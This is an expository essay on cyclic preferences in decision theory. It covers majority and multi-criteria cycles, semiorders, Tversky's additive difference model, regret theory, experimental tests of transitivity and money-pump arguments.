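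The political scientist Hannu Nurmi, in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, gives a similar example in which a decision maker compares three universities on publications, teaching and external impact. He argues that a person may prefer A to B on different grounds than she prefers B to C, which leaves open the grounds she will use to compare A and C. He also cites May's argument about choice probabilities. If "x is preferred to y" means that people usually choose x when offered x and y, it describes only choices from that pair. Nothing follows logically about choices between x and z, so transitivity has to be established by observation.

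### Three voters

Now suppose that three friends want to share one of these flats. The first cares only about rent, the second only about commute and the third only about size. They rank the flats as follows:

- **First friend:** $x \succ z \succ y$
- **Second friend:** $y \succ x \succ z$
- **Third friend:** $z \succ y \succ x$

Suppose three voters rank three options, from best to worst, as z, y, x; y, x, z; and x, z, y. If they vote on each pair, y beats x, z beats y and x beats z, each by two votes to one. The same arithmetic produces a cycle when one person compares the options on three criteria and prefers whichever is better on two of them. Majority preferences can therefore form a cycle even when every voter's preferences are transitive. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician.

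The same thing can happen whenever we pool judgments from several people. If we record only how often each flat wins, we get

$$p_{yx} = p_{zy} = p_{xz} = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

which violates weak stochastic transitivity. The log odds are about 0.69 on each link and add up to about 2.08 around the loop, whereas Bradley–Terry scores would require a total of zero. Yet each friend has a perfectly good utility function. Chaining assumes that all the links belong to one ranking, and here they come from three.

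Not every disagreement leads to a cycle. Any two strict majorities share at least one voter. In the cycle above, some voter must therefore prefer both x to z and z to y, and so rank $x \succ z \succ y$. By the same argument, some voter ranks $z \succ y \succ x$ and another ranks $y \succ x \succ z$. A majority cycle among three options therefore requires at least one voter with each of these three rankings, so each option is somebody's last choice. If the flats instead lie along a line from the city centre to the suburbs, and each voter likes a flat less the further it is from her favourite spot, then nobody ranks the middle flat last and the majority preferences can't form a cycle.

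Combining judgments across both people and criteria can fail to settle even which of two options is better. Nurmi illustrates this with a version of Ostrogorski's paradox in which three advisers compare two applicants for a professorship.

| | Research | Teaching | Funding | Adviser's overall choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | A | B | A | A |
| Adviser 2 | A | A | B | A |
| Adviser 3 | B | B | B | B |
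| Majority on each criterion | A | B | B | |

Two of the three advisers favour A overall, but B wins on two of the three criteria. The winner depends on whether we combine the answers by adviser first or by criterion first.

### Differences too small to count

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a series of 1,000 cups of coffee. The first has no sugar, and each later cup has one grain more than the cup before it. A drinker who likes unsweetened coffee can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so he is indifferent between them, but he clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

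Duncan Luce introduced *semiorders* in 1956 to describe such preferences. Each option still has a number, but the agent has a preference only when the difference exceeds a threshold ε:

$$x \succ y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad U(x) - U(y) > \varepsilon$$

Strict preferences are transitive under this rule because two gaps larger than ε add up to more than 2ε, but indifference is not, because ten unnoticeable steps can add up to as much as 10ε. The even swaps method relies on a chain of indifferences, so unnoticed differences can build up over a series of swaps, just as biases do.

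Thresholds can produce a cycle of strict preferences when there are several criteria, but never when there is only one. In an example that the encyclopedia takes from George Schumm, an agent chooses between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. There are only three noticeable differences: the red ball is more attractive in box 1 than in box 2, the green ball in box 2 than in box 3, and the blue ball in box 3 than in box 1. Each pair of boxes differs noticeably in only one colour, so the agent prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1.

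A *lexicographic semiorder* ranks the criteria by importance as well. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, describe the rule as deciding by the first criterion on which the options differ by more than a fixed threshold. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gives the example of an employer who considers intelligence far more important than experience. The employer knows that test scores are unreliable, so he disregards differences in IQ of up to 3 points and chooses the more experienced applicant in those cases. Suppose there are three applicants:

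| | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 120 | 6 |
| y | 123 | 4 |
| z | 126 | 2 |

Suppose someone comparing three candidates prefers x to y and y to z because x has more experience than y, and y more than z. But z's IQ is 6 points higher than x's, which is enough for IQ to decide, so he prefers z to x. The preferences form a cycle because the deciding criterion changes between pairs. Tversky used the same rule to design gambles, and several of his experimental subjects had cyclic preferences over them.

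The employer could avoid the cycle by sorting the applicants into fixed bands, such as 120–122, 123–125 and 126–128, and comparing experience only within a band. He would then rank z first, y second and x third. But he would also treat scores of 122 and 123 as different and scores of 120 and 122 as equal, which makes little sense if the scores are unreliable.

### Adding up differences

People can have cyclic preferences without ignoring any information. In Tversky's *additive difference model*, an agent compares two options one criterion at a time, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results:

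$$x \succeq y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi_i\bigl(u_i(x_i) - u_i(y_i)\bigr) \ge 0$$

Here $u_i(x_i)$ is the value of option x on criterion i. The *difference function* $\varphi_i$ converts a difference in value into an advantage or disadvantage. It is continuous and increasing, and $\varphi_i(-\delta) = -\varphi_i(\delta)$, so an advantage for x is an equal disadvantage for y.

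Tversky thought that people often find it easier to compare options criterion by criterion than to judge each option as a whole. It is simpler to compare two candidates' intelligence than to work out the combined value of one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability. People can also cancel differences that are roughly equal, much as the tenant did with even swaps. Tversky expected people to compare this way more often when information arrives one criterion at a time, as in an election campaign where the candidates respond to each issue in turn.

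If all the difference functions are linear, with $\varphi_i(\delta) = t_i\delta$, the sum is just $U(x) - U(y)$, where $U(x)$ is the sum of the $t_i u_i(x_i)$. The agent then has a utility function. Tversky proved how little else is possible:

- **Three or more criteria:** preferences are transitive if and only if every difference function is linear.
- **Two criteria:** they are transitive if and only if $\varphi_1(\delta) = \varphi_2(t\delta)$ for some positive t, i.e. the two functions are the same apart from a change of unit.
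- **One criterion:** they are always transitive.

We can see why by using the same function φ on every criterion. Suppose x differs from y by (a, −a, 0), and y differs from z by (b, 0, −b). The advantages and disadvantages cancel in both pairs, so the agent is indifferent. Option x then differs from z by (a + b, −a, −b), and transitivity requires these to cancel too, so

$$\varphi(a+b) = \varphi(a) + \varphi(b).$$

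The only continuous functions that satisfy this for all a and b are linear. With two criteria, the differences would be (a, −a) and (b, −b), which add up to (a + b, −a − b). The two terms in each pair cancel whatever φ is, so transitivity doesn't restrict its shape.

The three flats are an example. Flat x differs from y by (2, −1, −1), and y differs from z, and z from x, by the same numbers in a different order. All three preferences therefore depend on whether φ(2) is larger or smaller than 2φ(1).

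| How differences count | φ(1) | φ(2) | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sign counts | 1 | 1 | $x \succ z \succ y \succ x$ |
| In proportion to their size | 1 | 2 | $x \sim y \sim z$ |
| As their squares | 1 | 4 | $x \succ y \succ z \succ x$ |
| Differences of 1 don't count | 0 | 2 | $x \succ y \succ z \succ x$ |

The first row is majority rule over the criteria. It is a limiting case of the model, because the sign function jumps at zero and is flat everywhere else. Tversky notes that the lexicographic semiorder is also a limiting case. Chaining assumes that two one-point steps are worth the same as one two-point step, which is true only in the second row. The cycle runs in one direction when small differences get disproportionate weight and in the other when large differences do.

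The theorem implies that an agent with three or more criteria and a curved difference function has a preference cycle among some of the possible options, though she may never encounter those options. Tversky warns that such cycles can be very hard to find without knowing the shape of the functions. He also extends the model to choice probabilities by making $p_{xy}$ an increasing function of the sum. With three or more criteria, weak stochastic transitivity then forces the difference functions to be linear, and therefore implies strong stochastic transitivity.

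In *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022), the philosopher Peter Baumann gives an example with two criteria, taste and price. Fred can get a slice of pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca for $6. Paying $2 more hardly matters to him, but paying $4 more does. Each step up adds 0.3 in taste and costs 0.001 in money, for a net gain of 0.299. Going from saltimbocca back to pizza loses 0.6 in taste but gains 0.799 in money, for a net gain of 0.199. He therefore prefers spaghetti to pizza, saltimbocca to spaghetti, and pizza to saltimbocca. Differences in taste count in proportion to their size and differences in price don't, so Tversky's condition for two criteria fails. Baumann stresses that Fred notices the $2 difference, so this isn't a threshold of perception.

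Tversky describes a car buyer in the same position. The buyer starts with the basic model for $2,089 and agrees to power steering for another $78, then a radio for $47, then power brakes for $64, and so on until the price reaches $2,593. He then realises that he would rather have the basic car than pay $504 for all the extras.

### Regret

David Bell, and independently Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed *regret theory* in 1982 to explain choices between gambles. Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* starts from the observation that people may regret a choice when they learn another would have turned out better, and may give up some money to avoid that regret. In regret theory, the value of an outcome depends on what the agent would have received from the other option.

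Bikhchandani and Segal (2021), in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, write the rule as

$$X \succ Y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \sum_i p_i\,\psi(x_i, y_i) > 0$$

where state i has probability $p_i$, and the two gambles pay $x_i$ and $y_i$ in that state. The function ψ(x, y) measures the agent's elation at winning x when the other gamble would have paid y, or her regret if it is negative. It increases with x and decreases with y, and ψ(x, y) = −ψ(y, x). An agent is *regret averse* if large differences have a disproportionate effect, so that for any x > y > z,

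$$\psi(x,z) > \psi(x,y) + \psi(y,z).$$

We can turn the three flats into gambles by replacing the criteria with three equally likely states and the scores with dollars. Gamble x then pays $3, $2 or $1, while y pays $1, $3 or $2 in the same states. Leaving out the common factor of 1/3, the comparison of x with y is

$$\psi(3,1) + \psi(2,3) + \psi(1,2) = \psi(3,1) - \psi(3,2) - \psi(2,1),$$

which is positive for a regret-averse agent. The same three terms appear when we compare y with z and z with x, so her preferences are $x \succ y \succ z \succ x$. This is the reverse of the cycle that the majority of criteria produces.

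Each of these gambles pays $3, $2 or $1 with equal probability, so an agent who maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. They differ only in which payoffs occur together. Chaining assumes that an option has the same value in every comparison, but a regret-averse agent values y differently depending on whether she is comparing it with x or with z.

Loomes, Sugden and Chris Starmer looked for cycles in an experiment with less symmetrical gambles, which Bikhchandani and Segal describe.

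| | State 1 (30%) | State 2 (30%) | State 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A significant number of participants preferred A to C, C to B and B to A. The experimenters suggested that the gap between 8 and 0 in the second state feels important, while the gaps between 8 and 4 and between 4 and 0 don't. Regret theory can reproduce this cycle. If ψ(x, y) is the square of $x^{0.8} - y^{0.8}$, with a minus sign when y is larger, the sums are 8.55 in favour of A over C, 0.65 for C over B and 1.39 for B over A.

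Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, showed that regret-based preferences are transitive only if they amount to expected utility. In the formula above, transitivity would require

$$\psi(x,z) = \psi(x,y) + \psi(y,z)$$

for all payoffs. If we define u(x) as ψ(x, 0), then ψ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), and the formula simply compares two expected utilities. This is like Tversky's result, with states in place of criteria. Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, found that one step of the 2011 proof fails if preferences can be incomplete. One of their counterexamples is an agent who doesn't weakly prefer any gamble to any other, which makes her preferences trivially transitive. The theorem itself covers only complete preferences, so the counterexamples don't contradict it.

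Regret theory drops transitivity but keeps much of the usual theory of rational choice. In *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, Sugden (1993) derives a form of it from axioms similar to Savage's, removing transitivity and strengthening some of the others. But in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden (1987) point out that when someone's preferences between pairs form a cycle, it is unclear what she should choose from a set of three or more options.

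Cycles over small sums may not extend to large ones. In the formula above, if there is one cycle, there are also cycles among gambles arbitrarily close to any given gamble and among gambles that are far apart. Bikhchandani and Segal doubt that real preferences are like this. People may plausibly find the difference between 8 and 4 negligible, but this is much less plausible for 8,000 and 4,000. They show that a version of regret theory in which regret isn't simply averaged over the probabilities allows cycles among similar gambles without cycles among very different ones.

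### Rule, pooling or error?

A cycle may also be the result of random error. Suppose an agent prefers x to y and y to z, has transitive preferences, and gives the wrong answer to each comparison with probability e. If her errors are independent, the probability that her three answers form a cycle is

$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e).$$

Suppose someone has a consistent ranking but answers each comparison wrongly 10% of the time, with independent errors. Any set of three options then has a 9% chance of forming a cycle. Twenty options contain 1,140 sets of three, so we would expect about 103 cycles from error alone. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of a cycle in any one set to below 1%.

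Repetition doesn't remove cycles that come from pooling. The three friends would vote the same way every time. These cycles disappear when we look at each person's answers separately, and there is a limit to how strong they can be. A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so for any mixture of such rankings

$$p_{xz} + p_{zy} + p_{yx} \le 2.$$

The friends' proportions are two thirds on each pair, so they add up to exactly this limit. If each proportion were 70%, the total would be 2.1, and transitive rankings alone could not explain it. Errors that are equally likely in every comparison can't push the expected total above 2 either.

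Cycles that come from a decision rule persist when one person answers the same questions repeatedly. The rule also predicts their direction, as it did for May's students. An experimenter can therefore choose options for which a rule predicts a particular cycle, and test whether that cycle is more common than its reverse.

But one person can also resemble a group of voters. Suppose the tenant considers only rent on some days, only commute on others and only size on the rest. Her preferences are transitive every day, but if she makes each comparison equally often in each mood, she will choose y over x, z over y and x over z each two thirds of the time. Unless the three proportions add up to more than 2, we can't tell from repeated choices whether someone switches between transitive preferences, as she does, or follows a cyclic rule with occasional errors.

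## Do people's preferences really form cycles?

In 1969 Tversky designed five gambles to produce cycles in the preferences of people who ignore small differences in probability. His experiment is still the best-known evidence that people have such cycles, and much of the later debate is about how to interpret it.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
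| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed a gamble's prize in figures and its chance of winning as the black part of a disc. People can easily see that $5.00 is more than $4.75, but have trouble seeing that 8/24 of a disc is more than 7/24. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the table, but the better chance of winning when they were far apart. Someone who does this prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

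Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and kept the eight who chose roughly in this way. To qualify, they had to prefer the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs, and e to a. The eight then came back once a week for five weeks and chose four times from each of the ten pairs at each session, making 20 choices per pair. Tversky mixed in pairs of unrelated gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of each session, the students played one of their chosen gambles for money.

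Participant 1 chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and his statistical test rejected transitivity for five of them. One participant explained that he went by the prize when two gambles differed a little and by the probability when they differed a lot. When Tversky asked whether this could make his preferences intransitive, the participant said he didn't think so.

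The eight made all these choices after the screening, so it doesn't explain the cycles, but it does mean that six out of eight is too high an estimate of how common the pattern is. The spacing of the gambles mattered too. Tversky gave 36 other students a single session, and 13 of them met his screening criterion with the original gambles. Only six did when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he used smaller prizes that were ten cents apart.

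He found a similar pattern when students compared college applicants on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. After another round of screening, the students' choices violated weak stochastic transitivity in 31% of the sets of three applicants, compared with the 20% he would have expected from random variation around transitive preferences. When one student saw his cycles, he said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but then called the rule behind them a reasonable way to choose.

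### Cycles from changing rankings

A cycle in someone's majority choices doesn't prove that her preferences are ever cyclic, as the tenant with changing moods showed. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an adviser who always meets her student at whichever of two places is nearer to where she is teaching that day. By distance, she ranks three places x, y, z on Mondays, y, z, x on Wednesdays and z, x, y on Fridays. Over a term, she chooses x over y two times in three, and likewise y over z and z over x, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky's participants made their choices over five weeks, so their rankings may have changed in the same way.

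Not every set of choice probabilities can come from a mixture of orderings, in which a person draws a ranking at random on each occasion and chooses by it. As with the three friends' votes, each ranking agrees with at most two of the three links in a cycle, so $p_{xy} + p_{yz} + p_{zx}$ can't exceed 2. Since $p_{zx} = 1 - p_{xz}$, we can rewrite this limit as the *triangle inequality*:

$$p_{xy} + p_{yz} - p_{xz} \le 1$$

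The adviser reaches this limit exactly, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Suppose someone else chooses x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time. If her choices come from a mixture of orderings, she must choose x over z at least 80% of the time. If she chooses it only 70% of the time, she satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but violates the triangle inequality. The adviser satisfies the triangle inequality but violates weak stochastic transitivity, so neither condition implies the other.

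With up to five options, choice probabilities fit some mixture of orderings exactly when they satisfy every triangle inequality. For five options there are 20 such inequalities, two for each set of three options.

### Tversky's data again

Regenwetter and colleagues tested all 20 inequalities together for each of Tversky's participants. Six participants violated at least one inequality, but only Participant 3's violations were clearly significant (p = 0.01), with one other participant's on the borderline. Participant 3 chose a over d 60% of the time and d over e every time. Under a mixture of orderings, this participant would then choose a over e at least 60% of the time, but did so only 25% of the time. Participant 1 violated six of the inequalities by smaller amounts. For example, given this participant's other choices among a, d and e, a mixture would require choosing a over e at least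 six times in 20, but the participant did so three times. Deviations of this size can easily arise by chance (p = 0.34).

Tversky's statistical test also had a flaw. When observed choices violate a condition, the best-fitting probabilities that still satisfy it lie on the boundary of what it allows, where some of them are exactly one half, so the usual chi-square distribution doesn't apply. Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity in Tversky's data. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction. In 2005 Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson compared several models using Bayesian methods and concluded in Tversky's favor, but they didn't include mixtures of orderings.

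Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 University of Illinois students, this time without screening anyone. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in each of three sets of five. One set was Tversky's, with the prizes converted to 2007 dollars. In another, every gamble had an expected value of $8.80. The third offered prizes such as 15 sandwiches or 40 film rentals.

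This gave 54 sets of answers, three for each student. According to the table of results, 36 of them satisfied every triangle inequality (the article's text gives 23). Only two violated the inequalities significantly, no more than we would expect by chance from 54 tests at the 5% level. But both came from the same student, one for each of the two sets of cash gambles, which is harder to attribute to chance.

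Counting cycles alone would have been misleading. The researchers split each set of answers into 20 rounds, with one choice from each pair per round, and counted the cycles of three gambles in every round. The student who failed had 29 cycles with one set of cash gambles and 46 with the other. Twelve sets of answers that passed had more than 29, and the highest count was 55. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would average 50, because a quarter of all sets of three gambles would form cycles. Many of these students may have been close to indifferent, and the experiment didn't let them say so.

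The coin-tosser also passes the triangle test, since 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 is well below 1. Passing therefore doesn't show that someone has a stable ranking, or any preference at all. The researchers estimated that their test would detect about 77% of violations if the true probabilities were spread evenly over all the combinations that mixtures of orderings rule out. It would miss more if most real violations were small.

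They also reanalysed 107 datasets that pooled different people's answers, and found only four significant violations. This is weaker evidence, because pooling can hide a minority with cyclic preferences. If 27% of people share a cycle and everyone else is evenly split on every pair, the group chooses each link of the cycle 63.5% of the time. A cycle of three such links still satisfies the triangle inequality, which allows each link to be chosen up to two thirds of the time.

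### Changing preferences or errors?

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, compares two assumptions about why people's answers vary. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that people draw a new ranking for every choice, independently of earlier choices. To make independence more realistic, they put other gambles between repetitions of a choice. Birnbaum's alternative is that people keep the same true preferences throughout a block of questions, may change them between blocks, and sometimes answer wrongly.

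It matters which assumption is right, because choice proportions don't record which answers someone gave together. A person could have cyclic preferences in every session, with $x \succ y \succ z \succ x$ in two sessions out of three and the reverse cycle in the third. She would choose x over y, y over z and z over x two thirds of the time each, just like the adviser. She would pass the triangle test although her preferences are never transitive. We would see the cycles if we looked at her answers session by session.

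Researchers use this in *true-and-error models* by asking each question twice in the same block. If a person answers a question wrongly with probability e, her two answers differ with probability $2e(1-e)$, whatever she truly prefers. So if 18% of repeated questions get different answers, we can estimate e at 10%. At that error rate, the chance of giving the same cyclic pattern both times is less than 1% for someone with a transitive ranking of three options, and 53% for someone whose true preferences are cyclic.

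Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, fitted a model of this kind with a separate error rate for each question. They used gambles for which two theories of risky choice predict cycles. Few people repeated a cyclic pattern, and the results were consistent with everyone having transitive preferences. *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty* reached the same conclusion about cycles predicted by regret theory and by majority rule.

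Errors can also make someone fail the triangle test even if her preferences are transitive and never change. Suppose she always ranks x above y and y above z, but makes errors 10% of the time when choosing between x and y or between y and z, and 30% of the time between x and z. Her probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z, and x over z are then 90%, 90% and 70%, which violate the triangle inequality.

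Regenwetter and colleagues do not include such errors in their model. They consider error a reasonable explanation for people who nearly always choose the same way, but many participants choose each option about half the time. A theory that allows error rates near 50% can fit almost any pattern of choices. When Sopher and Gigliotti explained cycles in choices between gambles as errors, they needed error rates above 25%. The two sides disagree about why choices vary, but both find little evidence of stable cycles.

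*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* compares explanations for the moral choices of 28 people. Each person's answers were consistent with a single transitive ranking plus errors, and also with a mixture of orderings. The single ranking fit poorly under a tight limit on errors, and a Bayesian comparison favoured the mixture. The study therefore found no evidence of moral cycles, but it suggests that people's moral preferences are uncertain or changeable.

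### Experiments built to produce cycles

Experiments based on regret theory have found cycles in the direction the theory predicts, but regret may not be the cause. Starmer and Sugden concluded that regret was the best explanation, although small changes in how they presented the problems affected the results. Humphrey attributes this sensitivity to *event splitting*, in which people give a prize more weight when it appears under two separate events than when it appears once with the combined probability.

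Event splitting could explain two links of the cycle that Loomes, Starmer and Sugden observed, B over A and C over B, without assuming that people feel regret. Their gamble B pays the same prize in two states. The experimenter has to list those states separately in the choice between A and B, because A pays in only one of them, but can merge them in the choice between B and C, because C always pays the same amount. Splitting the states would then make B look better beside A than beside C.

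Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used a mathematical paradox to design lotteries that might lead to cycles. Here is a simple version, in which each lottery pays one of three equally likely amounts, independently of the others:

| Lottery | Possible prizes |
|---|---|
| A | $2, $4, $9 |
| B | $1, $6, $8 |
| C | $3, $5, $7 |

Lotteries A, B and C all have an expected value of $5. A pays more than B in five of the nine combinations of outcomes, B pays more than C in five of nine, and C pays more than A in five of nine. Someone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore have cyclic preferences. Butler and Pogrebna found evidence of such preferences using both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. Birnbaum later replied that people with changing but transitive preferences could have made the same choices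 if they also made errors.

Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's gamble experiment and fitted a simplified version of his additive difference model, in which people compare options one criterion at a time. The model fitted most participants very well, and many of them violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicted. These results support Tversky's account of how people compare gambles. But the adviser also violates weak stochastic transitivity, so the violations alone can't rule out a mixture of orderings.

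The newest experiments address that objection more directly. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments, one of them a preregistered replication, analysed with the method Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. Some participants violated transitivity, and simple rules of thumb explained their violations well. Participants were transitive much more often when the display made it easier to evaluate each option as a whole, as Tversky would have expected.

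### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, separate preferences from noise by looking at how long people take to choose. People tend to decide faster and make fewer errors when they have a strong preference, so errors tend to be slow. The researchers infer that someone prefers x to y if, for every time limit t,

$$p_{xy}\,F_{xy}(t) \ge p_{yx}\,F_{yx}(t),$$

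with a strict inequality for some t. Here $F_{xy}(t)$ is the share of her choices of x that she makes within time t. In other words, she never chooses y more often than x among the answers she gives before any deadline, and for some deadlines she chooses x more often.

The method allows the strength of a preference to vary between occasions and identifies which option the person prefers on average. These average preferences can't form a cycle just because the person's utility function changes. If the strength of preference on each occasion is the difference between the two options' utilities, the average strengths add along a chain and sum to zero around any loop, so they can't all be positive, as a cycle would require.

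Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments on gambles. In one, Participant 27 chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 65% of the time, and the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 90% of the time, but chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one 60% of the time. The response times confirmed all three preferences. Participant 26 also violated weak stochastic transitivity, with 55%, 80% and 60% on the three links, but the response times didn't confirm the last one. The triangle inequality leads to the same conclusions about both participants. Participant 27's percentages add up to 215%, more than the 200% that a mixture of orderings allows around a loop, while Participant 26's add up to 195%.

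Among the possible cycles where response times revealed every preference, 19% in one experiment and 14% in the other involved genuinely nontransitive preferences. The researchers conclude that no model that combines transitive preferences with noise can explain these choices.

That conclusion assumes that noise averages out to zero for each pair and that stronger preferences lead to faster answers. The second assumption could fail if people use different rules at different times. Choosing by the prize may be quicker than weighing the probabilities, even when the preference is no stronger. Because the method treats faster choices as stronger preferences, it could then wrongly classify a person who switches between two transitive rankings as having cyclic preferences.

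The dispute has long extended to the data. In one of the two experiments, a brain-imaging study, Kalenscher and colleagues scored how intransitive each participant's preferences were. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, objected that the score was not based on a model of choice, and reclassified the participants using weak stochastic transitivity and mixtures of orderings.

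### How common are stable cycles?

In the Illinois experiment, one person in 18 had significant cycles over cash gambles by the triangle test. The rate in Tversky's experiment is the same if we assume that none of the ten students he screened out would have had any. With only one case in 18, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from almost zero to 27%. True-and-error models also suggest a low rate, because few people repeat their cycles.

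The estimates of 14% and 19% from response times can't be compared directly with the share of people who fail a test based on choice frequencies, because they are percentages of sets of options, not of people. Someone can have a few cycles among hundreds of possible ones and be transitive nearly everywhere else. If the assumptions about response times hold, occasional cycles are fairly common, even though few people have enough of them, or strong enough ones, to fail such a test.

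Cycles also depend on the options. The Illinois students had no significant cycles over sandwiches, film rentals and the other non-cash prizes. In the most frequent cycles in the data that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues analysed, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up the better chance to get all the money back at once.

The evidence for real cycles is strongest for small trade-offs in the same direction. This is awkward for anyone who wants to replace a hard comparison with a chain of easy ones, because a natural way to build such a chain is from small steps.

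## Is it irrational to have cyclic preferences?

A few people still have cyclic preferences after experimenters allow for errors and changing rankings. The best-known argument that these people are irrational is the *money pump*, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes developed in 1955 from an idea of Frank Ramsey's. It is meant to show that a person with cyclic preferences would pay for something she could have kept for free.

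Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells the story of a professor whose dean has three contracts on his desk.

| Contract | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The professor prefers contract A to B and B to C, because each time he gets a higher rank for only $500 less. But he prefers C to A, because a difference of $1,000 matters more to him than rank. He starts with A. The dean lets him pay $20 to exchange A for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. The professor now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer him the same trades again.

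The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this works only if money can be added to the options, and if the professor will always pay something for an exchange he likes, however much he has already paid. The payments can shrink, and if he halves them each time, he never loses more than $40 in total, but he still pays for a contract he already had. He could escape by never paying for anything. Gustafsson replies that if the professor really prefers A to B, he must prefer it by some margin, so he would pay some small price for it.

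### Seeing the trades coming

The professor may refuse to take part if he knows what the dean is planning. An argument about rationality has to assume that he does know, because losing money to someone with more information isn't a sign of irrationality.

We can predict what he would do by *backward induction*, which means starting with his last choice and using it to work out the earlier ones. Suppose only the final exchange costs money, and let A⁻ be contract A minus $20. He prefers A⁻ to B, so if he held B, he would pay to get back to A. When he holds C, he therefore expects that accepting B would leave him with A⁻. He prefers C to A⁻, so he keeps C. When he holds A, he expects that he would keep C if he accepted it. He prefers C to A, so he makes that one free exchange and stops.

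*Money pump with foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) describes a scheme that works even if the professor foresees the later offers. The dean makes three offers and repeats any that the professor refuses. The professor will accept the last offer, whatever it is, because he always prefers what is offered to what he has. If he accepted C at the start, his second choice is effectively between A⁻ and B, and he gets A⁻. If he refused C, his second choice is effectively between B and C, and he gets B. Since he prefers A⁻ to B, he accepts C, then B, and then pays $20 to get A back.

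This prediction depends on what the professor would do after refusing the first offer. But if refusing is irrational, then once he has refused, he has some evidence that he is irrational and may not trust himself to choose well later.

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid the problem by asking for the payment first. The professor holds A, and accepting any offer ends the game.

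| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps A but pays $20 | Gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Exchanges A for B | Gets offer 3 |
| 3 | Exchanges A for C | Keeps A for free |

At offer 3, he would take C. Offer 2 is then a choice between B and C, and he would take B. So offer 1 is a choice between A⁻ and B, and he pays the $20, although he could have kept A by refusing every offer.

This argument assumes only that he stays rational, and expects to stay rational, after rational choices. Suppose it were rational to refuse offer 1. At offer 2, he would then still be rational and expect to stay rational after another rational choice. If it were also rational to refuse offer 2, he would go on to choose C. But he prefers B to C, so refusing offer 2 would not be rational, and he would take B. Since he prefers A⁻ to B, it was not rational to refuse offer 1.

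The loss can be large. If the professor will always pay one cent more to move up one step in his cycle, and there are about 100 million possible offers, then by the same reasoning he will pay more than a million dollars at the start to keep A.

### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson lists the premises that the argument needs:

- **Unexploitability:** it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
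- **A margin:** if you prefer x to y, you would still prefer x if it were worse by some small amount.
- **Backward induction:** you use it at any point you can reach without an irrational choice.
- **Separability:** what is rational at any point depends only on the options that remain, and not on the ones you have passed up.
- **Invulnerability:** if your preferences would force you to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.
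- **Possibility:** somebody could actually face this series of offers.

Because of the invulnerability premise, it doesn't matter that few people will ever meet such a dean. Gustafsson's reason for the premise is that whether you are rational shouldn't depend on luck. Without it, the argument would show only that cyclic preferences are costly in unusual circumstances.

Rabinowicz devised the first money pump that works against people with foresight, but in the same paper he questioned whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational. He did so by comparing cyclic preferences with a way of changing one's beliefs that a persistent bookmaker can also exploit.

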